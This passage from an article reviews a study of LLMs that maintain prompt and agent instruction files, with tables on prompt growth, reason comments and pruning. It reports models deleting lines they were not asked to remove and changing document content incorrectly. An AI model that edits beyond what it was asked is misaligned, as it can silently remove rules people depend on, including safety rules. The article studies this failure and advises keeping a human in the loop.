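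Hiding the comments from the executor also helped. When the executor could read them, prompts ended with an excess of 28.5 percent instead of −0.1 percent, without meeting any more requirements. A team that writes reasons into an instruction file may therefore want a tool that removes them before the agent reads the file.

### Stronger maintainers accumulate more

Chakrabarti repeated the 15-round test with stronger Claude models as maintainer, keeping Haiku 4.5 as executor. The with-comments figures below are the no-comments results plus the reported differences.

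| Maintainer | Excess without comments | Excess with comments | Requirements met without comments | Requirements met with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 68% | −3% | 40.9% | 39.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | 207% | 18% | 38.5% | 41.4% |
| Opus 5 | 572% | 221% | 45.3% | 53.6% |

Without comments, the strongest maintainer built prompts nearly seven times the reference size. It may generate more possible causes for each complaint and write a rule for each cause. If so, better models alone won't stop the ratchet.

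Comments removed the most text for Opus 5 and raised the share of requirements met by 8.3 points, but its prompts were still more than three times the reference size. This doesn't fit the paper's claim that comments stop growth. Each maintainer had only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Comparison with ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet

The next test used requirements from real user requests (WildIFEval) and coding conventions (CodeIF). It compared comments with versions of ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method by Suzgun and colleagues that rewrites its whole list of advice every round. Sonnet 5 maintained each prompt for six rounds, and a language model judged the responses. The table gives excess size, then the share of requirements met.

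| Method | WildIFEval | CodeIF |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | 38.5% / 42.7% | 1.7% / 34.4% |
| ACE-style | 95.7% / 40.9% | 29.9% / 28.3% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 305.7% / 48.8% | 101.0% / 33.2% |
| Comments | 14.5% / 47.8% | −32.7% / 35.7% |

Comments produced the smallest prompts on both sets. Dynamic Cheatsheet met slightly more of the user requests but needed a much longer prompt. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other two methods, because their designers meant them to collect advice that a model can use or ignore, and Chakrabarti adapted them to write binding rules. Each result comes from one run on 32 puzzles.

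On CodeIF, even the maintainer without comments kept its prompts close to the reference size, so the ratchet didn't appear in every setting. The commented prompts were a third smaller than the reference and met barely a third of the requirements, which suggests they lacked rules they needed. The maintainer also used about twice as many tokens with comments as without, though fewer than either rival.

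### Pruning real instruction files

Chakrabarti also tried comments on 11 instruction files from public repositories, each of which someone later rewrote completely. A model read each repository's history before the rewrite and wrote a comment for every rule. Sonnet 5 then pruned the old file once with the comments and once without. Haiku 4.5 attempted 37 coding tasks under each version, and two model judges scored how well its responses followed the rules in the rewritten file.

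| File | Average number of rules | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the repository's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

With comments, the maintainer deleted 17.1 percent of the rules, against 6.0 percent without them, and compliance was 6.6 points higher. Pruning with comments improved compliance by only 2.1 points over leaving the original file alone, which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to prune at all.

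The comments in this test included both reasons and recommendations for what a maintainer should do next with each rule. A stronger model, Opus 5.5, wrote them, so some of the benefit may come from following its advice. A fairer test would give Sonnet 5 the reasons without the recommendations.

### Cutting too much

The repositories' own rewrites removed 75.4 percent of the rules, and compliance fell by 4.5 points. The file histories suggested that such rewrites throw out needed rules, but this test can't confirm that because the judges scored only the rules that remained in the rewritten file. Failures caused by missing rules didn't count, so the full drop in compliance could be larger. The measured drop shows that the executor followed the surviving rules less well, perhaps because the deleted text had helped to explain them.

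The size of the cut doesn't explain the damage either. Pruning without comments removed about seven rules per file and lost the same 4.5 points as rewrites that removed 84. A few badly chosen cuts could have caused that loss, but so could chance in a test with 11 files and one run. Task selection also favoured the original file, because Chakrabarti kept only tasks with at least one pass under that file.

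Other studies found that models deleted too much even when they knew what to remove. With the exact lines marked, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 19.5 percent of Ebrahimi and colleagues' tasks, mostly because it deleted other lines or added code. Reviewers of answer keys likewise removed correct words from keys that needed no changes. A model told to cut is likely to cut something even if the text has no surplus.

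Repeated editing can damage a document by changing text incorrectly as well as by deleting it. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), deletion accounted for 70 to 73 percent of the degradation caused by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 percent with Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The stronger models mostly did harm by changing content incorrectly, and a check for missing passages would overlook most of that harm.

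Rules for rare cases are the most exposed to a bad cut. Each of Chakrabarti's puzzles had only two or three requirements and the programs checked two per round, so a wrongly deleted rule would soon produce a complaint. Suppose instead that a rule matters in one task out of a hundred, and that deleting it always causes a failure there. The chance of seeing no failure in the first 69 tasks is

$$0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$$

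By the time a missing rule causes a failure, the maintainer may have made many other edits, and people might not connect the failure with the missing rule. If the rule was meant to stop an agent from deleting a customer's data, even one failure is unacceptable.

Chakrabarti warns that automated deletion based on recorded reasons will remove some instructions that were added for real reasons, and recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting safety-relevant instructions altogether. The exemption requires someone to mark those instructions in advance.
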